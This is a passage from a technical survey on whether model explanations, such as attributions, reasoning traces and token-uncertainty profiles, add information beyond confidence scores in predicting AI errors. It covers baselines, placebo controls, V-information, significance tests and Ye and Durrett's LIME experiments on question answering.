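The relation between answer probability and error may even reverse when a model's reasoning is switched on. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and fitted a linear predictor of correctness to six signals. At 8 billion parameters, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With the other five signals held constant, higher confidence in an answer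 was therefore associated with a greater chance of being correct when reasoning was off and a lower chance when it was on.

That is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that the log-probability predicts error with reasoning on. A signal can have a negative weight when fitted alongside five related signals and still be positively related to correctness on its own. The weights are also single estimates without confidence intervals. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative both with reasoning on (−0.379) and with it off (−0.080). Still, the weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others, so an error predictor fitted to direct answers shouldn't be trusted on answers that follow reasoning.

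### Agreement as a baseline

Agreement is the strongest baseline in Althoubi's comparison. With eight samples per question, it reached these AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics used for fitting (in domain) | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Four other benchmarks (out of domain) | 0.805 | 0.869 |

The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. However, the advantage of switching reasoning off held on only three of the five benchmarks when each was considered separately, and it did not hold in comparisons between different models.

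An in-domain AUROC above 0.9 leaves little for an explanation to add. Althoubi combines six signals, two of which come from the reasoning text (its length and its number of hedging words). The other four are agreement, a probe, the answer's log-probability and the entropy of the answer tokens. Over all five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting, the combination beat agreement alone by an average of 0.012 AUROC. On the four new benchmarks, the average difference was −0.0003, and individual models ranged from −0.039 to +0.030. These results compare AUROC for one linear predictor, so they do not prove that the other five signals add no information.

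Agreement misses errors when all the samples give the same wrong answer, because it is then at its maximum. Althoubi found that reasoning makes this more likely. The chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on the competition mathematics. An explanation would be most valuable on questions where the samples agree on a wrong answer, and an average over all questions could hide that gain. Measuring agreement also takes eight or ten runs instead of one. If that is too much computation for practical use, a single-run baseline is a reasonable second comparison, though it should be reported as such.

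Multiple-choice tests put a limit on agreement and on most other scores, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If a is its accuracy and c is the chance of a lucky guess, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and Althoubi shows that the AUROC of any signal from the model's own output cannot exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

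The first term is the share of correct answers that the model did not guess, which a perfect signal could separate from every error. The second is the share that were lucky guesses, which look just like errors and so count half. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, and the ceiling is 0.735. Its agreement AUROC was only 0.605, but no explanation from the same model could have raised it above that ceiling. A reader who knows the subject could, because they can tell which guesses were right.

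### The input and the difficulty of the question

An explanation may improve on a strong confidence score only because it reflects properties of the input. For example, heat maps of blurred X-rays look different from heat maps of sharp ones. If the model makes more errors on blurred X-rays than on sharp ones with the same confidence score, the heat maps will predict errors, but so would a simple measure of blur. The input-only control checks for this with an error predictor that receives the confidence score and features of the input but no explanation. For reasoning text, the control must also receive the model's answer, for the reasons given in the previous section.

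A crude baseline makes the explanation look more useful than it is. An error predictor with thirty attribution features should be compared with one that uses a similar number of input features and the same kind of classifier. If the attribution features still predict errors better, the explanation has probably made information in the input easier to use, since an attribution cannot contain more information than the input and the model provide.

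Studies of probes use a similar check. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are. The probes did only modestly better than this classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. They predicted the model's decision whether to intervene, not its errors, but the same reasoning applies to errors, because accuracy that the prompt's words alone can achieve is not evidence of anything further inside the model.

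Question difficulty is harder to deal with. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A feature that only marks which question is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 answers. Within either question, its AUROC is 0.5 because it has the same value for all ten answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore also reports a within-question AUROC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

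Measuring prediction across questions and measuring it between answers to the same question can lead to opposite conclusions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states early in the reasoning predict a correct answer. When the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The first result matters to someone deciding which of many answers to check, and the second to someone choosing between several attempts at one problem.

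Difficulty for people is a poor substitute for difficulty for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the model starts to write, and they predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Their predictions of the success rate also got worse as the model's reasoning setting went up. Calculating a success rate requires an answer key, so researchers can use it as a control but not to predict errors on new questions. A probe that uses only the question is a usable alternative. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), such a probe predicted whether the answer would be right before the model had produced any tokens, although it generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning. Its predictions cannot depend on the reasoning text, which does not exist yet.

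### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of a real one but lacks some of its content. The simplest kind shuffles the explanations, so that each prediction gets another prediction's heat map. This should give no gain on held-out data. If there is a gain, the test is faulty, for instance because someone picked the best of many predictors on the test data. A stricter version shuffles only among predictions with the same class and nearly the same confidence, which keeps whatever the explanation reveals about class and confidence and removes the rest.

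A second kind comes from an untrained model, a copy of the network with random weights. Its heat maps still depend on the input, since edges and bright areas affect the activations of a random network too, but they owe nothing to what the real model has learned. With invented figures, a full comparison could look like this:

| The error predictor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.75 |
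| Score and shuffled heat maps | 0.75 |
| Score and heat maps from an untrained model | 0.78 |
| Score and input features | 0.79 |
| Score and real heat maps | 0.80 |
| Score, input features and real heat maps | 0.80 |

Comparing only the first and fifth rows would show a gain of 0.05. An untrained network provides most of that gain, and only 0.01 remains once the error predictor has the input features. The 0.05 is still an improvement for someone who has no other error predictor, but it isn't evidence that the model's learned reasons help predict its mistakes.

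Experiments with people need placebos as well, such as the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment.

### Token uncertainty along the reasoning text

Some signals could count as either an explanation or a baseline. One is the uncertainty trace profile from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), which follows a model's uncertainty from token to token while it reasons. The profile uses three measures of uncertainty: the entropy of the next-token distribution, p(1 − p) for the chosen token's probability p, and how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the model's weights. Computing each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer gives six curves. Five numbers summarise each curve: its average over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, its slope, and how straight it is. The full profile therefore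 has 30 numbers.

A logistic regression on the profile predicted correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on school mathematics problems, and 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. On a set of logic puzzles, results were close to chance for two of the five models. All five are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues compared the profile with two earlier methods that use the model's internal signals. They did not compare it with text length or agreement among samples.

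No feature in the profile depends on what the words mean. All of them come from the model's probabilities, which makes the profile look like a confidence score. Yet it can't be computed without the reasoning text, and it describes how that text came about, so a researcher could also call it a set of explanation features. The choice changes the result, as the mathematics figures show:

| Model | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty about the next token | Both | Gain over the first column |
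|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.682 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.755 | 0.787 | 0.807 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.642 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.144 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.685 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.042 |

If uncertainty about the answer counts as the confidence score and uncertainty about the next token counts as the explanation, the explanation raises the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.14. If both count as confidence, the comparison does not yet test the explanation, and its wording would have to improve on the "Both" column. Even the first column is a more demanding baseline than a final probability, because it uses the answer's probability throughout the reasoning.

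The second interpretation is better for finding out what a person or a verifier gains from reading the text, since someone can have every token probability without reading a word of it. The first suits a developer deciding whether to store token probabilities during the reasoning or only at the answer.

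## Estimating the added information from data

The error rates were known in the worked examples, but with real predictions a researcher has to estimate them from a limited sample. The usual method is to train two error predictors, one with the explanation features and one without, and compare their forecasts on new predictions.

### The nested comparison

Statisticians call this comparison nested, because one predictor's inputs include all of the other's. It takes five steps:

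1. Collect predictions with known outcomes and record the confidence score C, the explanation features E and the error indicator Z for each.
2. Set some of them aside as test data.
3. On the rest, train a confidence-only predictor, which estimates the probability of error from C.
4. On the same data, train a combined predictor of the same type, which receives both C and E.
5. For each test item, subtract the combined predictor's log loss from the confidence-only predictor's. The average difference estimates the added information in bits.

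The log loss on one item is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are the test data and both predictors have learned the correct error rates from training. The confidence-only predictor then gives every prediction a 20% risk of error, while the combined predictor gives flagged predictions a 50% risk and the others a 10% risk.

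| Prediction | Number | Loss, confidence only | Loss, combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, wrong | 125 | 2.32 | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| Flagged, right | 125 | 0.32 | 1.00 | −0.68 |
| Not flagged, wrong | 75 | 2.32 | 3.32 | −1.00 |
| Not flagged, right | 675 | 0.32 | 0.15 | +0.17 |

The flag makes the forecast worse for 200 of the 1,000 predictions, but the difference averages 0.120 bits over all of them, as expected. The individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.597 bits. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.019 bits and a 95% interval of 0.083 to 0.157. With only 100 test items of the same kind, the standard error is 0.060 and the interval is 0.003 to 0.237, which barely excludes zero.

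Detecting smaller gains requires many more test items. When both predictors are well calibrated and the gain is small, the variance of the differences is about twice their average (in natural-log units). The interval therefore has an even chance of excluding zero when the number of test items is roughly 11 divided by the gain in bits, which is about 90 items for a gain of 0.12 bits and 1,100 for a gain of 0.01 bits.

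The test data have to be separate because extra features always seem to help on the data used for training. When thirty columns of random numbers are added to a logistic regression with 1,000 training items, the measured gain is about 0.022 bits on those items and about −0.022 bits on new ones. The standard error above treats the two trained predictors as fixed, but training them on another sample would give a somewhat different gain, so it's worth repeating the whole procedure over several splits.

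### What the difference estimates

The result depends on the type of error predictor. Xu and colleagues, whose measure of usable information replaces the ideal reader with the best predictor from a limited family, call that family V. The V-entropy H_V(Z|C) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach from C. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to information beyond a baseline. With error as the target, their conditional V-information is

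I_V(E→Z|C) = H_V(Z|C) − H_V(Z|C,E)

Training approximates the lowest loss in each term, and averaging over the test data approximates the expected loss. If V contains every possible function, the result is the added information I(E;Z|C). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that V-information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction, so how well E predicts Z within a family can differ from how well Z predicts E.

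Hewitt and colleagues studied what language models represent about grammar. Earlier researchers had trained one probe on a network's internal representation of a word and another on a simpler baseline, the word's vector before the network had seen any context, then subtracted the second probe's score from the first's. This penalises the representation for losing information that the baseline still has. Hewitt and colleagues instead used a conditional method, which gives the baseline to both probes and fills the empty inputs of the baseline-only probe with zeros. For parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, the subtraction method gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits for the two upper layers, and the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the baseline already had.

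The same mistake is easy to make with explanations. One of the flags described earlier provided no information on its own but added 0.069 bits to the 0.091 bits provided by the confidence score. Subtracting the score's value alone from the flag's value alone gives −0.091 bits, and a researcher who relied on that difference would discard a useful feature.

The information measured for that flag also depends heavily on the family V. A logistic regression with one weight per feature gains nothing from the flag, but one that also includes the product of flag and score gains all 0.069 bits. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing V for reasons outside the theory. For example, if a clinic will use a short checklist, a simple family is the right choice.

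Conditional V-information is never negative if V satisfies what Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which requires that a predictor be able to ignore an input. Logistic regression can do this by setting the input's weight to zero, but a neural network can't if its first layer mixes the inputs at random and stays frozen. An estimate from real data can still be negative, usually because the combined predictor has overfitted.

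Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the estimation error for V-information without a baseline. One part of the limit grows with the family's capacity to fit noise, and the other depends on the number of items. The limit is far too loose to use here, so the ordinary standard error is the practical guide. With 1,000 items and forecasts kept between 1% and 99%, the second part alone is 1.14 bits at 95% certainty, while the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1 bit.

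### When the estimate is too high

A predictor's average log loss can't fall below the true entropy, but it can lie above it. Writing gap(C) and gap(C,E) for the excess of the confidence-only predictor and the combined predictor,

I_V(E→Z|C) = I(E;Z|C) + gap(C) − gap(C,E)

The comparison therefore gives a lower bound on the added information if gap(C) is zero, meaning that V contains the true relation between confidence and error. Otherwise the estimate may be too low or too high. *Data Checklist* notes that usable information is smaller than Shannon's mutual information when the family is limited. This holds without a baseline, since almost any family can learn one overall error rate exactly. It needn't hold when the baseline is a confidence score, because the predictor may fit the score badly.

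The crudest mistake in fitting the confidence-only predictor is to use the raw score without recalibrating it. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are wrong 35% of the time. Using the raw score puts the risk of error at 20%, which gives an average loss of 1.022 bits, while the true entropy is 0.934 bits. If the predictor that combines confidence with E learns its own intercept, it will correct the 20% to 35%, and E will seem to add 0.088 bits even if E is random noise.

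A trained baseline can also fail if it can't fit the way the error rate varies with confidence. Suppose a third of predictions have a confidence of 0.5, a third 0.7 and a third 0.9, with error rates of 40%, 10% and 40%. The best logistic regression on C predicts a 30% error rate for all of them. A flag that fires when confidence is 0.7 then appears to add 0.078 bits, even though it depends only on C and so adds no information beyond it. Reasoning models, where the weight on answer probability can turn negative, are a likely place to find relations like this. Since C is usually a single number, a few hundred items are often enough to fit a flexible curve, or a separate error rate for each narrow range of C. If adding the square of C to the baseline reduces the test loss, the baseline wasn't flexible enough.

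In principle, one could bound the added information from both sides by combining upper and lower bounds on the entropies involved, as Saad, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022) do in *Estimators of Entropy and Information via Inference in Probabilistic Models*. A guaranteed lower bound on added information needs a lower bound on H(Z|C) and an upper bound on H(Z|C,E), but log loss gives only upper bounds. Their method gets the lower bounds by using a model for which it can calculate the joint probability of all the variables. They demonstrate it on an expert system for liver disorders, which has a formula for that probability, but nobody has such a formula for X-rays, heat maps and a classifier's mistakes.

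### The likelihood-ratio test

Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem when testing whether a new blood test improves a forecast that already uses age, sex and blood pressure. Their standard method is the likelihood-ratio test, which fits regressions with and without the new features to the same data and doubles the difference in total log-likelihood. If the new features add nothing, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature.

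For a single flag, a test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 167 for the 1,000 predictions and 16.7 for 100 predictions in the same proportions. The smaller value still has a p-value below 0.0001, although the held-out interval for 100 items barely excluded zero. The test measures only how unlikely so large a difference would be if the flag were useless. The interval estimates the size of the gain, which is less certain because the differences for individual items vary much more when there is a real gain than when there is none.

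So the likelihood-ratio test is better for detecting whether there is any added information, and the held-out comparison is better for estimating how much. The test assumes independent items and regressions with a fixed number of coefficients, so it doesn't suit error predictors such as large decision-tree ensembles. A badly shaped baseline can also distort its result as easily as it distorts the held-out comparison. In the example with error rates of 40%, 10% and 40%, the flag would wrongly appear highly significant.

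### Differences in AUROC

Most papers on error detection report the AUROC with and without the explanation. The AUROC is easy to read, but it changes little when the baseline is already good. Suppose a normally distributed feature averages half a standard deviation higher for errors than for correct predictions, independently of the score. Adding it to a useless score raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64, but adding it to a score that separates the two groups by two standard deviations raises the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.928.

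Many studies test such a difference for significance incorrectly. The usual test is DeLong's, which divides the difference between the two AUROCs by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*). *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) reported that this test often contradicted the regression it was based on. In a study of prostate cancer, body mass index was a significant predictor after adjustment for the established predictors (p = 0.001), but the increase in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

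They simulated 2,000 data sets of 500 patients for each of many settings. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, and DeLong's test at most 0.6%. That caution costs a great deal when the marker is real:

| Strength of the new marker | Strength of the old marker | Detected by likelihood ratio | Detected by DeLong |
|---|---|---|---|
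| 0.2 | 0 | 61% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 91% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 91% | 36% |

(Strength is the difference in means between patients with and without the disease, in standard deviations, and the two markers are independent.)

*Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) examines the common practice of developing and testing a model on the same data. If a new feature is useless, its true weight is zero and the models with and without it tend towards the same ranking of patients, so the difference between their AUROCs doesn't follow the normal distribution that the DeLong test assumes. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (2012) adds that both the test statistic and its estimated variance are seriously biased.

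This doesn't rule out DeLong's test on held-out data, which machine-learning researchers normally have. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* argues that the test is valid even for nested models if they are fixed before the test and the test data are independent of the training data. That seems right, but the result then applies to two particular trained predictors. A combined predictor that overfits thirty features can perform worse than the confidence-only one even if the explanation contains information about errors.

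Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the new feature once, in the regression, and using the AUROC only to describe the size of an improvement. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* follows this advice for six measures from blood counts, none of which was significant by the likelihood-ratio test. The study still gives intervals for the change in AUROC to show how large a benefit would be consistent with the data. It describes these intervals as approximate because Demler and colleagues did not check such intervals for useless markers.

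### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers proposed net reclassification improvement because the AUROC is insensitive. In its simplest form, it is the sum of two differences. The first is the share of errors whose estimated risk rises when the new feature is added, minus the share whose risk falls. The second is the share of correct predictions whose risk falls, minus the share whose risk rises. The maximum is 2. In the 1,000-prediction example, the risk rises for 125 of the 200 errors and falls for 675 of the 800 correct predictions, which gives (125 − 75)/200 + (675 − 125)/800 ≈ 0.94.

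Net reclassification improvement can rise even when the new risk estimates are less accurate, because it counts only the direction of each change. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a true error risk of 10% and half 40%, and the confidence-only predictor estimates both correctly. Exaggerating these estimates to 5% and 50% adds no information. But it raises the estimated risk for four-fifths of the errors and lowers it for three-fifths of the correct predictions, so net reclassification improvement is 0.80. The AUROC is unchanged, and the log loss is 0.029 bits worse. An explanation that merely makes an error predictor overconfident could therefore score nearly as well as the useful flag.

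### Permutation tests and nearest neighbours

A permutation test shows how large a gain could arise by chance, without a formula for the gain's distribution. The researcher shuffles the explanation features among predictions with the same confidence, recalculates the gain, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the real gain exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the features are related to error beyond what the confidence score explains. In the 1,000-prediction example, the real flag marks 125 errors, while shuffled flags would mark about 50, give or take 5 or 6.

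Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, used this idea to test whether human experts add information to an algorithm. They paired cases with identical or similar inputs to the algorithm, then randomly swapped the experts' forecasts within each pair. If most swaps make the forecasts less accurate, the experts must be using information that the inputs leave out. To test whether an explanation adds information to a confidence score, one would pair predictions by score and swap their explanations. Pairing by full inputs wouldn't work for most attributions, because identical images have identical heat maps, so swapping them changes nothing.

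Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so in practice a permutation test shuffles the feature within bands of similar confidence. In a wide band, say from 0.7 to 0.8, a feature that only tracks the score will still look informative, because shuffling also breaks its link with the score. Narrow bands leave few predictions to shuffle. The test also gives a p-value, not the amount of added information, so it can replace the likelihood-ratio test but not the held-out comparison.

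Other methods estimate mutual information without training an error predictor. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distance from each point to its closest neighbours to estimate how densely the data lie around it, then calculate the information from these densities. Xu and colleagues note that these estimators don't scale to data with many dimensions. They could handle a flag and a confidence score, but not a heat map with thousands of pixels.

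Xu and colleagues also criticise newer estimators based on neural networks. One of them can't give estimates above the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at a time. This limit hardly matters here, because with 64 examples it is 6 bits, and a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit. But an ordinary classifier can estimate the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome directly, so there is little reason to use anything more elaborate.

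### REV and information about the label

The best-known use of conditional V-information on explanations, *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), measures how much a written rationale adds to the bare answer rather than how well it predicts model errors. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", a program writes the empty rationale "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." *REV* then fine-tunes two copies of the language model T5 Large to produce the answer, one from the empty rationale alone and the other from the empty rationale and the real one. The real rationale's score is the log-probability of the answer with it minus the log-probability without it. A positive score means that the rationale supports the answer and adds something new.

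Unlike older metrics, REV does not give high scores to empty rationales. On a set of common-sense questions, it ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges did, with human-written ones at the top. But Chen and colleagues say that the empty rationale captures all the information in the question and the label. An ideal reader would therefore know the label from it, and the conditional mutual information would be zero. The positive scores depend on T5 failing to extract all the information in the empty rationale, so they measure how much a rationale helps T5.

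REV also scores a rationale against the answer it comes with, whether that answer is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning of two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% against 77%) but had a higher average score (0.99 against 0.92). Within each model, right and wrong answers had similar distributions of scores, and most scores were positive. Chen and colleagues also added noise to another model's input, which made it choose wrong answers and write plausible reasons for them. Similarly, REV did not drop until the noise passed a certain level.

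The score therefore looks like a poor explanation feature for predicting errors in these 2022 models, although Chen and colleagues didn't compute an AUROC or control for confidence. *RORA* (2024) also scores rationales with conditional V-information. To measure added information with either metric, one would replace the label with the error indicator, and the empty rationale with the question, the model's answer and its confidence score.

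### Repeated samples and repeated tests

Studies of language models often sample several answers to each question. If the 1,000 predictions in the example were eight answers to each of 125 questions, they would not be independent. The standard error would rise from 0.019 to 0.040 if the loss differences for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.053 if they were always identical.

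The remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which draws 125 questions at random with replacement, keeps all eight answers to each, and recalculates the average gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Althoubi, whose 74,944 samples come from only 1,171 problems, resamples by problem. Training and test data must also be split by question, because an error predictor trained on seven answers to a hard question may recognise the question when tested on the eighth.

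A researcher who tests 20 useless features, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Correcting for every test reduces this risk. Althoubi's study compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with plain majority voting, on eight models and five benchmarks. Before correction, five of the 280 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. None was significant after a Holm correction across all 280, because the smallest p-value was 0.016 and needed to be below 0.00018. An earlier version of the study corrected separately for each model, which Althoubi describes as about six times too lenient. The study tested voting accuracy, but a search through explanation features has the same problem.

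### Test sets and graders

Some test sets contain as many wrong predictions as right ones because their makers discarded most of the right ones. This leaves the AUROC the same on average but changes other measures. If the 1,000-prediction example kept all 200 errors and a random 200 of the correct predictions, the flag would add 0.175 bits instead of 0.120, and four in five flagged predictions would be wrong instead of one in two. An error predictor trained on such data will greatly overestimate the risk of error in normal use until someone recalibrates it. Gains in bits are therefore comparable between studies only if their error rates are similar.

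The error indicator may also be wrong in a way that favours the explanation. Free-form answers need a grader, often another language model or a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that the AUROC is distorted if both the grader and the confidence score depend on answer length. Althoubi describes the problem as the score getting credit for detecting the grader's mistakes.

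A small grading bias can make length appear to predict errors. Suppose long and short answers are equally common and both are wrong 20% of the time, but the grader also marks a tenth of the correct long answers as wrong. The recorded error rates are then 28% and 20%, and length has an AUROC of 0.55 for recorded errors even though it doesn't predict real ones. The effect on the estimate of added information depends on which inputs reflect length. If only the explanation features do, the estimate is too high. If the confidence score also does, as the product of token probabilities does, the baseline captures some of the false signal and the explanation's measured contribution shrinks. Residualising on length doesn't fix this, because the labels are still wrong.

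Althoubi avoided most of the problem by grading answers by exact match. But on multiple-choice questions, responses that the grader couldn't match to any option counted as wrong. These responses tended to be longer, especially from the Gemma models, which made length look somewhat better at predicting errors than it was.

### Lucky guesses

Exact matching still counts a lucky guess as a right answer, which is why multiple-choice tests have the AUROC ceiling described earlier. By Althoubi's formula, 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on the four-option science questions were guesses (its accuracy was 0.386 and the chance rate 0.25). Its agreement AUROC was 0.605 (95% interval 0.543 to 0.663), well below the ceiling of 0.735. In all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test in the study, the AUROC was at least 0.094 below its ceiling.

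The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly at random. This assumption also limits how much information the model's output can provide about its errors. The uncertainty about whether one of Gemma's answers is wrong is initially 0.96 bits. Knowing exactly which answers were guesses would still leave 0.66 bits, because nothing in the output distinguishes lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The confidence score and the explanation can therefore provide at most 0.30 bits together.

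Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would lower the ceiling further, so the bound is, if anything, too high. But it can also be too low. Writers of hard multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options attractive, and a model that falls for them does worse than chance on questions it doesn't know the answer to. If Gemma got only 15% of those questions right, fewer of its correct answers would be luck and the ceiling would be 0.86. An AUROC above the ceiling may therefore mean either that the model doesn't guess evenly among the options or that something has gone wrong with the test.

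## Attributions as error predictors for text models

Ye and Durrett (ACL 2022) ran the clearest early test of whether attributions help predict a text model's errors. They trained error predictors with and without attributions. Both versions received the model's probabilities and a description of the input, so the comparison is nested, but they measured the gain by how well each predictor ranked the answers rather than in bits.

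Ye and Durrett's main base model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on SQuAD to answer questions by copying words from a passage. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model's exact-match accuracy on its test questions was 85.5%. Ye and Durrett then tested the model on three other datasets. Accuracy fell to 62.1% on SQuAD-Adversarial, which adds a sentence to the end of each passage that resembles the question but contains a false answer. It fell to 53.2% on TriviaQA, which uses text from the web, and to 50.7% on HotpotQA, where many questions need several steps of reasoning.

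### From word scores to an error predictor

For each question, LIME gave every word an attribution, based on 2,048 runs of the model with different words masked. Inputs differ in length and wording, so an error predictor can't use the raw list. Ye and Durrett instead added up the attributions of all words that share a property v:

F(v) = sum of the attributions of the words with property v

The properties combine 25 part-of-speech tags with three segments of the input (the question, the passage and the predicted answer). For example, one feature is the total attribution to proper nouns in the question. Adding a total for each whole segment gives 3 × 25 + 3 = 78 features.

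In one of their examples, the question is "Where was the practice place the Panthers used for the Super Bowl?" The right answer is San Jose, but the model answered "Stark Industries", a fictional company evidently named in the distractor. The question's proper nouns had a total attribution of 0.10, while verbs in the passage had 0.25. In a second example, which the model answered correctly with "Arizona Cardinals", the figures were 0.32 and 0.02. A reader could guess that the model got the first question wrong because it gave little weight to the names that distinguish the real event from the invented one.

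Two hand-picked examples can't show that the pattern is common, so Ye and Durrett checked for it with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They trained the forest on 500 questions from the new collection, each labeled by whether the base model had answered correctly, and tested it on the rest. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

They compared four ways of ranking the answers:

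- the maximum probability, with no training;
- a forest with seven features, namely the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer;
- an input-only control, which adds 78 features describing the same word categories without attributions, for 85 in total;
- the full predictor, which adds the 78 attribution features, for 163 in total.

The control includes the predicted answer's parts of speech, so information about what kind of answer the model gave is not counted as a benefit of the attributions.

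### How much the attributions added

The main measure was the area under the coverage–F1 curve, which is a risk–coverage curve with average F1 in place of the error rate. F1 here gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference answer. The area averages the curve over all levels of coverage. Ranking the answers at random gives an area equal to the model's overall F1, a. A perfect ranking gives at most a + a ln(1/a), which it would reach if every answer were either fully right or fully wrong. The first and last rows below are based on these two values.

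| Ranking of answers | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Maximum probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Probabilities and lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Input-only control | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Control plus LIME features | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Perfect, at most | 94.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 |

LIME features closed nearly two-fifths of the gap between the control and a perfect ranking on the adversarial questions, but less than a tenth on the other two collections. SHAP features did slightly worse on all three.

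The small gains over the control were consistent across the 20 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 0.4 on HotpotQA. But the splits all draw on the same questions, so these figures understate how much the gains might vary on a new sample of questions.

When the system answered only a quarter of the questions, adding LIME to the control raised the average F1 of those answers on the adversarial set from 82.9 to 92.3, about what the base model achieves on ordinary SQuAD. On TriviaQA, it raised the average from 84.2 to 85.4.

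Ye and Durrett also trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and moved it to two new tasks. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. For these tasks the table gives the ordinary AUC, on a scale of 100:

| Ranking of predictions | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 41.2 | 50.0 |
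| Class probabilities | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| Input-only control | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Control plus LIME features | 82.6 | 81.0 |

The control provides all but 0.6 points of the 41-point gain between the first and last rows for QNLI, so explanations deserve little credit for it. SHAP features added nothing on average. The base model was right on 50.5% of QNLI items, no better than chance. With only two classes to choose from, the control had mostly learned to do the task itself, helped by features such as whether the question's nouns also appear in the sentence.

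QNLI also shows why a feature's importance within an error predictor is poor evidence that it adds information. The forest's most important feature was the attribution to overlapping nouns in one of the two sentences, and the second was the plain word feature for the same nouns. These features are substitutes, so a forest can rely heavily on the attribution even though it would do almost as well with the word feature.

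Part of the gain may also come from attributions making the input easier to use. On MRPC, LIME's advantage over the control was 6.7 points with 100 training examples, 2.4 with 300 and 1.7 with 500. The gap narrowed with more data, which suggests that the control needed more examples to extract information that the attributions had already condensed. The advantage did not decline in this way on the three question-answering collections, and on SQuAD-Adversarial it grew from 3.7 to 6.5 points.

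### Why distractors suit attributions

Distractors cause many of the errors on SQuAD-Adversarial and affect which words the model relies on. They usually contain the wrong names, so a model that gives weight to the names in the question is less likely to be misled. The forest's two most important features were the attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage, ahead of the top probability. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the top probability was the most important feature.

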